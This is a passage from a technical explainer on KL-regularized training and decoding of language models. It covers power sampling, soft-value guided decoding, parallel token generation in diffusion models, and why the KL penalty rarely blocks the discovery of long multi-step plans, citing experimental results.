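If a policy adjusts each token only for that token's own reward, it gives plans with late rewards much less probability than the optimal policy does. In the two-step example, it follows the plan 8.6% of the time instead of 35.5%. The local penalty in the previous section had the opposite effect because it credited early steps with later rewards and left out only the later penalties.

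Adjusting each token without looking ahead avoids computing the exact soft value of a prefix, which depends on every possible continuation, and the number of these grows exponentially with length. Most of the evidence on what this shortcut loses comes from decoding, the process of turning a model's probabilities into text. Decoding methods don't change the model's parameters, so researchers can compare different amounts of lookahead on the same model.

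### Local and global normalization

Global normalization, as in the exponential formula, divides the weights of all complete outputs by the same number Z. Local normalization makes the probabilities sum to one after each prefix separately. If a policy weights each token by exp(immediate reward/beta) and normalizes locally, the probability of an output is

ref(y) × exp( r(y)/beta ) / ( Z(s_1) × Z(s_2) × … × Z(s_T) )

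where Z(s_t) is the normalizing number at prefix s_t. The numerator is the same as under global normalization, but the denominator now depends on the path. Outputs that pass through prefixes with a large Z lose probability to outputs that do not.

In the two-step example, the plan's weight is 0.546 and the normalizing number after the first step is 6.36, so local normalization gives the plan a probability of 0.546/6.36, or 8.6%. Outputs that skip the first step keep their full weight. The normalizing number is large because a valuable second step is available, which should make the first step more likely. Dividing by it removes this effect, so the first step stays at its reference probability of 10%.

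A partial remedy is to score the first step by the reward that the reference policy would earn on average after it. That average is 0.1 × 4 beta = 0.4 beta, which raises the first step's probability to 14.2% and the plan's to 12%. The soft value is also based on the reference's continuations, but it averages exponentials:

V(s) = beta × ln( average of exp( R/beta ) )

Here R is the reward still to come. The formula holds for text generation, where the environment adds no randomness. It gives 1.85 beta in the example, because the exponential puts far more weight on the one continuation in ten that succeeds. The plain average is too low because it is calculated as if the policy will take the second step as rarely as the reference does, when the policy will take that step 85.8% of the time.

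With either shortcut, the division into steps matters:

| Division | Reference probabilities | Immediate reward only | Reference's average outcome | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.01 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Two unequal steps | 0.5, 0.02 | 26.4% | 27.4% | 35.5% |
| Two equal steps | 0.1, 0.1 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 35.5% |
| Four equal steps | 0.316 each | 3.0% | 8.4% | 35.5% |

The order of the steps matters too. If the unequal plan's unlikely step comes first, a policy that uses only immediate rewards follows the plan 2.0% of the time instead of 26.4%. Without lookahead, KL-regularized policies suppress good multi-step plans, most of all those with an unlikely first step.

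### Sharpening with and without lookahead

Sharpening means making a model's likely outputs even likelier. It is a clean test of lookahead because the reward comes from the model itself and arrives at every token. The power distribution raises the probability p(y) of each complete output to a power α greater than 1, then normalizes once over all outputs. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, derive it as a KL-regularized optimum. If the reward is ln p(y) and beta is 1/(α − 1), the exponential formula gives

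p(y) × exp( (α − 1) × ln p(y) ) / Z = p(y)^α / Z

This reward is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own immediate reward. Adjusting each token for that reward alone means raising its probability to the power α and normalizing at every position, which is ordinary low-temperature sampling with a temperature of 1/α.

A two-token example by Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, shows the difference. A model starts with a 60% of the time and with b 40% of the time. After a, it writes a again with probability 0.9. After b, both tokens are equally likely. With α = 2, the probabilities are:

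| | aa | ab | ba | bb | All outputs starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Low temperature | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |
| Power distribution | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

Low-temperature sampling weights the first token a by 0.6² and b by 0.4². The power distribution also multiplies each weight by a lookahead factor, the sum of the squared probabilities of the token's continuations. This factor is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable Power Sampling* that, in general, multiplying the low-temperature next-token probabilities by such a factor and renormalizing gives those of the power distribution. The two methods agree at the last token because no continuations remain.

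Ji and colleagues also construct an example where lookahead improves accuracy. Asked for 2 + 2, a model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. It answers correctly 95% of the time after planning and 55% of the time after guessing. With α = 4, low temperature lowers the chance of planning to 16.5%, while the power distribution raises it to 55%. Overall, the original model answers correctly 71% of the time, compared with 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution.

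This advantage depends on the planning route having a single wording. If the model could write the calculation in ten equally likely ways, each text would be a tenth as probable, and its fourth power would be a ten-thousandth as large. The power distribution would then give planning a probability of about 0.1%, well below the 16.5% at low temperature. Looking ahead is only as useful as the reward, which here is the probability of an exact text and so favours routes that can be worded in few ways.

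### Sampling from the power distribution

Exact sampling is out of reach for real models, because Z sums over every possible output. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which here means revising a draft many times. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. The sampler picks a random position in the draft, and the model rewrites everything from there on. The new version replaces the old one with a probability of one or the following ratio, whichever is smaller:

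( p(new) / p(old) )^α × q(old) / q(new)

Here q is the probability of proposing each version. The unknown Z cancels from the ratio. After ten attempts, the model adds the next block. As the number of attempts grows, the distribution of drafts approaches the power distribution.

Karan and Du tested the method with α = 4 on MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions). The GRPO models they compared it with were trained only on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

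| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

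Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain in the first row. Lookahead adds between 3 and 15 points across the table, but two other papers did not reproduce the largest of these gains, which was for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a paper with the same main title, measured only a 2.7-point advantage for the MCMC method over low temperature. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, found the MCMC method 3.1 points worse than low temperature.

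Several groups have since made the sampling faster or better. Ji and colleagues estimate the lookahead factor directly. They take the eight most promising candidates for the next stretch of text and sample eight continuations of each from the model. For each candidate, they raise the continuations' probabilities to the power α − 1 and average the results. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method was one point more accurate than MCMC and took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5.

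Azizi and colleagues sample 64 candidates in parallel at low temperature. At each token, they multiply each candidate's weight by the normalizing constant that low-temperature sampling divided out. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the sampler copies those and drops the rest. With the same model, this method scored 76.1% on MATH500 and 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 74.8% and 81.5% for their MCMC baseline.

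Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu keep MCMC but don't choose revision points uniformly at random. Random positions mostly fall in routine text, so the sampler rewrites details and seldom reconsiders the approach. Their version favours positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, which they treat as a sign of a decision point. When the model rewrote its solutions from such positions, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for positions with the smallest jumps. They prove that, in an idealized tree of solutions, the number of revisions their method needs grows with the number of decisions, whereas with random positions it can grow with the number of tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, targeted revision solved 13.1% of problems from the 2026 AIME competition, compared with 9.5% for random revision and 6.4% for low-temperature sampling.

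### Do the gains come from the power distribution?

Talwar and colleagues argue that, at realistic budgets, these samplers search for probable text instead of sampling from the power distribution. In their tests of MCMC at high α, the sampler accepted a revision almost exactly when it was more probable, and then got stuck. Averaging over continuations has a similar problem because the probabilities of long texts differ so widely that the largest term determines the result. With 64 parallel candidates, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight candidates effectively contributed, and the final population had only six distinct prefixes.

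As a check, they replaced the weights with a crude rule. They generated 16 candidates and, every 64 tokens, kept copies of only the four most probable. On MATH500, this rule came within one point of the parallel sampler for all three models tested. It did worse on GPQA, but choosing the finished answer with the highest average log probability per token slightly beat the parallel sampler there. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu report that their own sampler beat selection from finished low-temperature answers in five of six comparisons with similar numbers of generated tokens. That result is still compatible with the critique, because revisiting decision points may also be a better way to search for probable text.

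Training a model towards the power distribution avoids the sampling problem. Talwar and colleagues did this with the sequence-level gradient. Their trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini gained two points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. The base Qwen2.5-7B ended up giving very short answers, because each extra token lowers a text's probability. Approximate samplers avoid this failure because they stay further from the optimum.

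Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found larger gains with a different training method. The model writes 16 candidate answers, and a frozen copy of the original model weights them much as the parallel sampler does. The model then learns most from those with the highest weights. On 250 MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one low-temperature answer and 79.2% with a 16-candidate sampler. After training, it scored 78.4% with a single answer.

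Their experiment also included a control without lookahead, a model trained to match the low-temperature probabilities at each token. On 200 MATH500 problems, with all models sampled at low temperature, the control scored 68.3%, the untrained model 70.1% and the model trained with whole-answer weights 78.5%. The benefit therefore came from information about complete answers. These results do not establish that the exact power distribution is the best target. In a related run with a smaller model, training sharpened the token probabilities by a power of only about 2, although the target was 4. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was about three points and required an extra term that pulled the model towards the low-temperature probabilities.

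### Guiding a frozen model towards a reward

Guided decoding uses lookahead to steer a frozen language model toward an outside reward, such as a helpfulness score. A second model, the scorer, estimates the value of each unfinished text, and the decoder uses these estimates to adjust the language model's token probabilities. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, an early example, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained the scorer to predict the reward a text would receive if the reference policy finished it. Adjusting each token by this prediction is the 12% case in the two-step example. This adjustment is optimal for an objective that assumes the reference policy takes over after the current token. Mudgal and colleagues describe that objective as more restrictive than the sequence-level objective.

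A blockwise version samples several continuations of up to 32 tokens from the reference, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. In a test that rewarded long responses, choosing among 6 blocks at each step matched choosing among 50 complete responses, at a similar KL divergence. In helpful and harmless dialogue, blockwise selection improved results substantially, while adjusting single tokens improved them little. Larger blocks gave a better win rate at the same KL divergence. However, the divergence figures for blocks are upper bounds that grow with the number of blocks, so they may exaggerate the disadvantage of small blocks.

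The two-step example shows why repeated selection needs so few samples. If an accurate scorer picks the best of nine samples at each step, the policy completes the plan 37.5% of the time. Picking the best of several complete attempts takes 44 attempts to reach 35.7%. Selection uses only the ranking of the samples, so rating the first step at 0.4 beta instead of 1.85 beta does no harm. This efficiency also matters when repeated selection is used as a safety method, which a later section discusses.

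The ranking itself can be wrong, though. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two branches, which the reference policy is equally likely to choose. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right, the reference earns 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. With a beta of 0.1, a policy guided by the average reward goes left 62% of the time, while one guided by the soft value goes right 99.8% of the time and then almost always earns the 1. As beta approaches zero, the chance that the policy guided by the average goes left and earns only 0.1 approaches 100%.

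Their method, Q♯, learns the soft value from the reference's own results. The guided model writes the start of an answer, the reference finishes it, and the scorer learns to predict the distribution of final rewards from each prefix. The formula for V then gives the soft value for any beta. Zhou and colleagues let the guided model write the start so that the scorer trains on the kind of prefix it will meet in use. With a scorer of 1 billion parameters and a beta of 0.1, the results on math problems were as follows, with KL divergence in brackets:

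| Model and test | Reference alone | Guided by average outcome | Guided by soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.4 nats) | 78.4% (2.7 nats) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.4 nats) | 85.1% (3.7 nats) |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.3 nats) | 27.1% (7.1 nats) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8 nats) | 46.7% (8.7 nats) |

The soft value improves accuracy by at most 2.2 points over the average but cuts the divergence by half or more. The arithmetic for right-or-wrong rewards explains much of this. Suppose one token leads to success with probability 0.5 and another with certainty. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum doubles the odds of the certain token relative to the other. Guidance by the average multiplies them by e⁵ = 148, which adds divergence for little extra reward. When success is rare, guidance by the average raises the odds too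 little. If one token never leads to success and another does so 5% of the time, the optimum multiplies the odds of the second by about 1,100, while guidance by the average multiplies them by 1.6. Q♯ also uses a different training loss and more than one round of data collection, so the soft value may not account for all of the improvement.

Either kind of lookahead can be enough when success depends on one early choice. Zhou and colleagues tested small models on finding a path through a star-shaped graph, where several branches leave a central node and only one leads to the goal. Ordinary training had taught the models to pick a branch at random and follow it. Both kinds of lookahead brought accuracy close to 100%, while REINFORCE left it no better than chance.

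### What lookahead costs

Azizi and colleagues timed several samplers on MATH500 relative to ordinary sampling. The figure for estimated continuations comes from Ji and colleagues.

| Method | Extra computation for each answer | Time relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | None | 0.9 to 1.2 times |
| MCMC | About 9 times as many tokens, in sequence | 16 to 28 times |
| Estimated continuations | 8 continuations for each of 8 candidates | 2.5 to 3.5 times |
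| Parallel candidates | 64 answers at once | 1.5 to 3.1 times |

The parallel method is fast because a graphics processor can generate many answers at once, but it still requires the computation for 64 answers. Training moves the computation earlier. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues generated 9,600 answers in a typical run, after which each new question needed only one. A learned scorer requires running a smaller model during every generation. In the experiments with Q♯, a 1-billion-parameter scorer raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

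More computation does not help if the samples contain no successes. After the first step of the two-step plan, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations sampled from the reference fail. The estimated soft value is then zero, and the probability of the first step stays at 10%. For the ten-step plan from the first section, only one continuation in a billion succeeds after the first step, so the value estimated from the reference's continuations would almost always be zero.

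## What if parts of a plan are chosen at the same time and independently?

If a policy chooses both steps of the two-step example simultaneously and independently, it follows the plan 3.8% of the time. The sequential policy follows it 35.5% of the time with the same reward, reference and beta. Both figures are exact optima, so the gap arises because the independent policy cannot represent "both parts or neither".

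### Sequential and independent choices

A sequential factorization, such as π(a) × π(b | a), lets each part of an action depend on the parts before it. By the chain rule, it can represent any joint distribution. An independent factorization, π(a) × π(b), lets each part depend on the situation but not on the other part.

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with city names. Suppose a model should write "New York" half of the time and "Mexico City" the other half. If it picks both words at once and independently, it writes "New City" or "Mexico York" half of the time, even though each word has the right probability.

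A distribution that a model can represent can still be hard to compute. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) cites the task of writing a large number followed by its prime factors. A model that writes the number first has to factor it, whereas a model that writes the factors first only has to multiply them. The order of the parts can therefore matter for a real network, even though it doesn't affect the exact optimum.

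Independent choices are common in control problems, where a network often has a separate output, or head, for each motor or button. In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, Flavin and Sen (2026) point out that a team of agents is mathematically the same case if every agent sees the full situation, with one group of heads per agent. Diffusion language models also choose tokens independently when they fill in several at once.

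### The two-step example with independent parts

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two parts. The reference gives each a probability of 0.1, and the reward is 4 beta if the policy takes both. In units of beta, the objective is

4 × p₁ × p₂ − KL(p₁ ‖ 0.1) − KL(p₂ ‖ 0.1)

where KL(p ‖ 0.1) = p × ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.9). Setting the derivative with respect to p₁ to zero gives

4 × p₂ = ln( p₁/(1 − p₁) ) + ln 9

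The left side is the value of making the first part more likely, and the right side is the extra penalty for doing so. The same equation holds with the parts swapped, and in the only solution each part has probability 0.195. The plan's probability is therefore 0.195² = 3.8%, and the policy scores 0.07 beta, compared with 0.43 beta for the sequential optimum.

Raising the probability of one part helps little unless the other part's probability has also been raised. Under the reference policy, the first part leads to the reward only one time in ten, so it is worth only 0.4 beta. A sequential policy can make the second part more likely only after it has taken the first. An independent policy has to make the second part more likely even in attempts where the first is missing. To complete the plan 35.5% of the time, as the sequential policy does, it would need to take each part with probability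 0.596. It would then take exactly one part in 48% of attempts and get no reward for them, and its KL divergence would be 1.48 nats, compared with 0.99 for the sequential policy. Its score would be −0.06 beta, which is worse than staying with the reference.

A larger reward changes the result abruptly:

| Reward | Each part, independent | Plan, independent | Plan, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 beta | 19.5% | 3.8% | 35.5% |
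| Just under 4.39 beta | 25% | 6.3% | 45% |
| Just over 4.39 beta | 75% | 56.3% | 45% |
| 5 beta | 91.5% | 83.8% | 60.0% |
| 6 beta | 97.5% | 95.0% | 80.3% |

The independent policy jumps from mostly usual behavior to mostly following the plan when the plan's value reaches 2 × ln 9 = 4.39 beta. Above that value, it follows the plan more often than the sequential policy does. The jump occurs because the independent policy can't mix the whole plan with usual behavior without also producing many half-finished plans, so it stays close to one or the other. Choosing the parts independently therefore suppresses coordinated plans of moderate value but doesn't rule out more valuable ones.

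How the plan is divided into parts also affects how often the policy follows it. Suppose the reward is 4 beta and the joint reference probability is 0.01. With two parts whose reference probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, the policy follows the plan 24.6% of the time, because under the reference the likely part is chosen half of the time, so choosing the unlikely part earns the reward half of the time. With four equally likely parts, it follows the plan only 1.6% of the time. If the reward for the four-part plan is 6 beta, the best independent policy follows it 98% of the time, but gradient training that starts from the reference stops at a local optimum where the policy follows it 3% of the time.

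### Language models that fill in several tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions. At each step, it uses the visible text to predict a distribution for every masked position, then fills in some of them. It chooses the tokens within a step independently, so each can depend on tokens from earlier steps but not on the others chosen with it. Filling in one token per step makes the model fully sequential.

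Kang and colleagues prove that filling in several tokens at the same time causes an error at least as large as the tokens' total correlation, which is the KL divergence between their true joint distribution and the product of their individual distributions. Training can't reduce this minimum, but it falls to zero when the model fills in one token at a time. For example, a perfectly trained model that shuffles a list of ten names always succeeds when it fills in one name at a time, but it succeeds 25% of the time with two names per step and 0.04% of the time with all ten at once.

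In another of Kang and colleagues' tasks, which is closer to the two-step example, the model must replace exactly one randomly chosen item in a list. At every position, keeping the item is much more likely than replacing it, so a model that picks the most likely token at all positions at once changes nothing and always fails. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on such tasks, its accuracy was close to 100% when it decoded one token at a time. With parallel decoding, accuracy still fell for shuffling and for replacing a random item, but stayed high for replacing an item at a given position, where the tokens don't depend on each other.

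### Reinforcement learning with an independence approximation

The training update can also treat tokens as independent. Many methods need the probability of a finished text, but a diffusion model can reach the same text through too many filling orders to sum over. An early method, d1, uses a mean-field approximation, which takes each token's probability given only the prompt and treats the tokens as independent. *DiFFPO* (2025) points out that this ignores the tokens the model had already filled in, and shows that the mismatch grows over the filling steps.

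Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, replace the mean-field approximation with the evidence lower bound (ELBO). They hide random parts of the text and score how well the model restores them from the rest, which gives a lower bound on the log probability of the whole text. They tested both estimates on Sudoku, with token-sized and whole-output actions. With the mean-field approximation, the model didn't learn effectively at either action size. With the ELBO, it learned at first and then collapsed when actions were tokens, but learned quickly and stayed stable when the action was the whole output.

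The equivalence between tokens and whole outputs requires token probabilities that multiply to the probability of the text. A single token's share of the ELBO is not a probability, so the collapse doesn't contradict the equivalence.

The full comparison covered two models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three output lengths. The method wd1 is a successor to d1 that also uses a mean-field estimate.

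| Model and task | Before training | d1 | wd1 | Whole-output ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 86.0 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| LLaDA, grade-school math | 75.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Dream, Sudoku | 8.5 | 61.7 | 33.0 | 71.8 |
| Dream, Countdown | 11.2 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 66.8 |
| Dream, grade-school math | 79.3 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

The advantage is large on the puzzles, where one wrong entry can make the whole answer wrong, and small on math problems. However, the methods differ in more than the estimate, and d1's 61.7% with Dream shows that a mean-field update does not always prevent learning. The Sudoku ablation is better evidence, but it covers only one task.

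Ou and colleagues also compared estimators of the KL penalty on whole outputs. Training was stable with k2 in the loss, stagnated with k3 and collapsed with k1. They attribute k3's failure to its exponential term, which becomes unstable when the log ratio covers a whole text. The k2 and k1 results fit the earlier analysis, in which k2 in the loss has the correct gradient for a single action and k1's gradient averages zero. Estimating the ELBO takes extra computation, but generation takes up most of the training time. Using four random maskings per estimate instead of one lengthened training by 61%.

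### Treating each filling step as an action

A different solution is to treat each filling step as one action. The model draws the tokens within a step independently, so the product of their probabilities is the exact probability of the step. *d2* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) both split the policy gradient over the steps in this way. The second paper estimates each step's contribution by letting the model complete the rest of the text in one go.

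Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, learn a score for unfinished texts that approximates the soft value divided by beta. Their loss pushes the log ratio of each step's tokens towards the change in this score. They trained LLaDA with a beta of 0.1 to write 256 tokens in 128 steps, or two tokens per step on average. Accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points on grade-school math, 12.0 on competition math, 55.7 on Countdown and 72.6 on Sudoku.

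Their target is the exponential formula over all possible sequences of steps, and the model can't always reach it. The log ratio of a two-token step is a sum of one number per token, but the soft value may rise only when both tokens are right. If two closely linked tokens fall into the same step, the same problem arises as with the two parts in the example.

### Committing to one answer

An independent policy can represent any single plan by giving each part of that plan a probability of one. Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin (2026) use this fact in *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* to improve parallel generation without changing the factorization. In their example, a model should write "I am" 40% of the time and "he is" or "she is" otherwise. Ordinary training fits each word separately, so the model writes an ungrammatical pair, such as "I is", 48% of the time.

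The same kind of fit does badly in the two-step example. If each part has the same probability as under the sequential optimum, 41.4%, the policy completes the plan 17% of the time. It scores 0.01 beta, less than the 0.04 beta from staying with the reference, because it so often leaves the plan half-finished.

Gushchin and colleagues instead train on (1 − P^α)/α, where P is the probability of the whole missing text and α controls how strongly the model favours complete answers. As α approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary loss. At α = 1, the optimum is the single most likely text. With only four passes through the network, their model solved 34.6% of grade-school math problems, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary diffusion model. Applying the same loss to each token separately reached 19.9% at best. The training was supervised, with one run per setting, but the results support the calculation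 above, in which an independent policy does well once it commits to a plan. The method reduces variety, and the setting that was best at four passes fell behind a milder one at sixteen, by 40.6% to 49.2%.

### Agents with many simultaneous controls

In *SAINT*, Landers, Killian and colleagues (2025) compared independent and sequential policies in a grid with up to 12 dimensions. The agent can activate any combination of 24 movements at each step, so it has about 17 million options. Some movements cancel each other out, and some combinations lead into a pit, so adding pits makes the best choice for each movement depend more on the others. The third policy in the table, SAINT, uses attention to relate the movements to each other before choosing. Scores closer to zero are better.

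| Interior positions with pits | Independent | Sequential | SAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −44.1 | −33.9 | −13.5 |
| 25% | −33.3 | −42.2 | −15.5 |
| 50% | −78.6 | −38.8 | −18.4 |
| 75% | −58.0 | −27.8 | −19.7 |
| 100% | −54.8 | −28.6 | −19.7 |

The sequential policy clearly beats the independent one only when at least half of the positions have pits. SAINT beats both, even though it still draws each part independently at the end. This suggests that much of the independent policy's deficit comes from how it learns to coordinate the parts rather than from independent sampling. Landers and colleagues say that drawing the parts independently loses no modelling capacity, which is true if each situation has one best combination, but not if the policy has to mix several. These experiments had no KL penalty towards a pretrained reference, so they don't directly test the 3.8% result.

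Flavin and Sen tested six ways of handling multi-part actions with three learning algorithms in four simulated environments, for 220 configurations in all. Sequential choice reached the highest performance overall, but not with PPO, where choosing the parts independently did better when the algorithm estimated each part's contribution to the return separately. Sequential choice is also slow, because the policy has to choose the parts one at a time.

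Choosing actions in a fixed order also has drawbacks. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to choose the actions of a whole football team, refining the joint action over several passes. Each update fits the exponential formula, with the team's previous policy as the reference. In full 11-against-11 games, the diffusion policy won 54% of the time, compared with 15% for a sequential policy. In an easy counterattack exercise, the sequential policy did better, with 95% to the diffusion policy's 75%.

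### What sequential refinement costs

Refinement can recover most of a coordinated plan's probability without choosing every part separately. Take the plan with four equal parts and a reward of 4 beta:

| Parts chosen together | Passes through the network | Best policy's probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 1.6% |
| Two | 2 | 27.9% |
| One | 4 | 35.5% |

The dependencies between the parts of a real task determine how many passes it needs. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) predicts these dependencies in a single pass and fills in together the positions that depend least on each other. A simpler rule fills in every token whose probability exceeds a threshold. In Kang and colleagues' tests, high thresholds beat a fixed number of tokens per step, but no rule was best on every task. Writing out intermediate reasoning also reduced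 the errors, but used eight times as many tokens.

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) feeds the model's tentative predictions back to it before it commits to them. In one example, this moves probability from "Harry Wars" to "Harry Potter". Some models are still most accurate when they don't generate tokens in parallel. According to *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the diffusion model OpenPangu-7B reaches its best precision when it fills in one token per step.

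## Does regularization keep training from finding good multi-step plans?

A KL penalty is rarely the main reason that training misses a good plan with many unlikely steps. The reward needed for the best policy to follow the plan despite the penalty grows in proportion to the number of unlikely steps, while the number of attempts needed to sample the plan successfully even once grows exponentially with it. For long plans, the search therefore usually fails before the size of the penalty matters.

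### Linear penalty, exponential search

Suppose a plan has n steps, the reference takes each with probability 0.1, and only the complete plan earns a reward. By the threshold derived earlier, the best policy follows the plan more than half the time once the reward exceeds about 2.3 × n × beta. But a policy that samples from the reference completes the plan only once in 10^n attempts on average.

| Steps | Reward needed | Average attempts until the first success |
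|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 beta | 100 |
| 4 | 9.2 beta | 10,000 |
| 6 | 13.8 beta | 1 million |
| 10 | 23.0 beta | 10 billion |

At a beta of 0.04, a reward of 1 is 25 times beta, so the best policy under the KL penalty would follow the six-step plan 99.999% of the time. Yet a training run of 100,000 attempts would have less than a 10% chance of including even one in which the plan succeeds. If none did, a developer might mistakenly blame the penalty.

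The penalty does not affect the search at the start of training, because the policy is a copy of the reference, so every log ratio is zero and the penalty has no gradient. Until some reward arrives, the policy samples from the same distribution with or without the penalty. Using the exact reward gradient instead of estimating it from samples would not help much either. The gradient towards each step is proportional to the probability of the whole plan, so as the plan becomes less likely, the number of updates needed to learn it grows almost as fast as the number of samples needed to find it.

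The penalty can slow the search indirectly by limiting how much practice on other tasks helps. Suppose practice on easier problems would raise the probability of each of the six steps to 0.3, but the penalty holds it at 0.15. Because the six probabilities multiply, halving each one raises the number of attempts needed to find the complete plan from about 1,400 to about 88,000.

The next table compares several changes to the six-step problem.

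| Change | Reward needed | Attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 beta | 1 million |
| Beta set to zero | Any positive reward | 1 million |
| A reference that takes each step half of the time | 4.1 beta | 64 |
| An equal reward for each step completed in order | 17.6 beta in total | About 60 |
| Practice on the last step first, then on the last two, and so on | 13.8 beta | About 60 |

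With a reward for each step, the policy needs about ten attempts to discover the first step. Once it takes that step reliably, it needs about ten more to discover the second, and so on. The total reward has to be somewhat larger because half-finished plans now also earn reward and compete with the complete one. The last row is a curriculum, which orders practice from easy to hard and leaves the reward unchanged. It requires a way to start the policy partway through the plan. Macro actions (next section) can also shorten the search.

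### Critical tokens and a selective penalty

When the policy already succeeds fairly often, a strong penalty can itself be the obstacle. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers in a fixed written format. Each line copies the remaining digits, adds one pair and records the carry. Supervised training covered numbers of up to N digits. Reinforcement learning then used numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

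On longer numbers, failures usually began at a few particular tokens. For example, a model trained on numbers of at most five digits would close a list with a bracket where it should have written a comma and a sixth digit. Vassoyan and colleagues call a token critical if a mistake there almost always makes the final answer wrong and the pretrained model is much less certain there than in the rest of the output.

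They measure the reference's certainty at each token as

J = ( H_max − H ) / H_max

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token probabilities and H_max is the highest possible entropy. In the model trained on up to seven digits, certainty was on average 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. The modified penalty multiplies each token's log ratio by J^m. With m = 150, the value in the main experiment, a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.87 keeps less than a billionth.

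In the two-step example, suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the reference gives the remaining 0.9 probability at each step to a single alternative. The certainty is then 0.973, and each step keeps 1.6% of its penalty. With a reward of 4 beta, the best policy would follow the plan almost always, instead of 35.5% of the time.

Vassoyan and colleagues compared the two penalties on eight-digit sums, starting from the model trained on up to seven digits. The model learned better with the weighted penalty. Its probability of making the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the ordinary penalty it often fell back towards its starting value. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in a test with nine random seeds, values of m from 10 to 500 gave a slight advantage with wide error margins. Performance began to decline at m = 1,000 and dropped sharply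 at 10,000. An exponent that large removes the penalty except where the reference model gives one token nearly all the probability, so the drop suggests that the penalty on routine tokens was useful.

The ordinary penalty in this comparison was very strong, with a coefficient of 5 against a maximum reward of 1. If that coefficient is taken at face value, the best policy can raise the odds of a right choice by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. With a coefficient of 0.04, the limit would be e^25. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong uniform penalty blocks learning at critical tokens, but weak evidence about the small penalties common in training with verifiable rewards.

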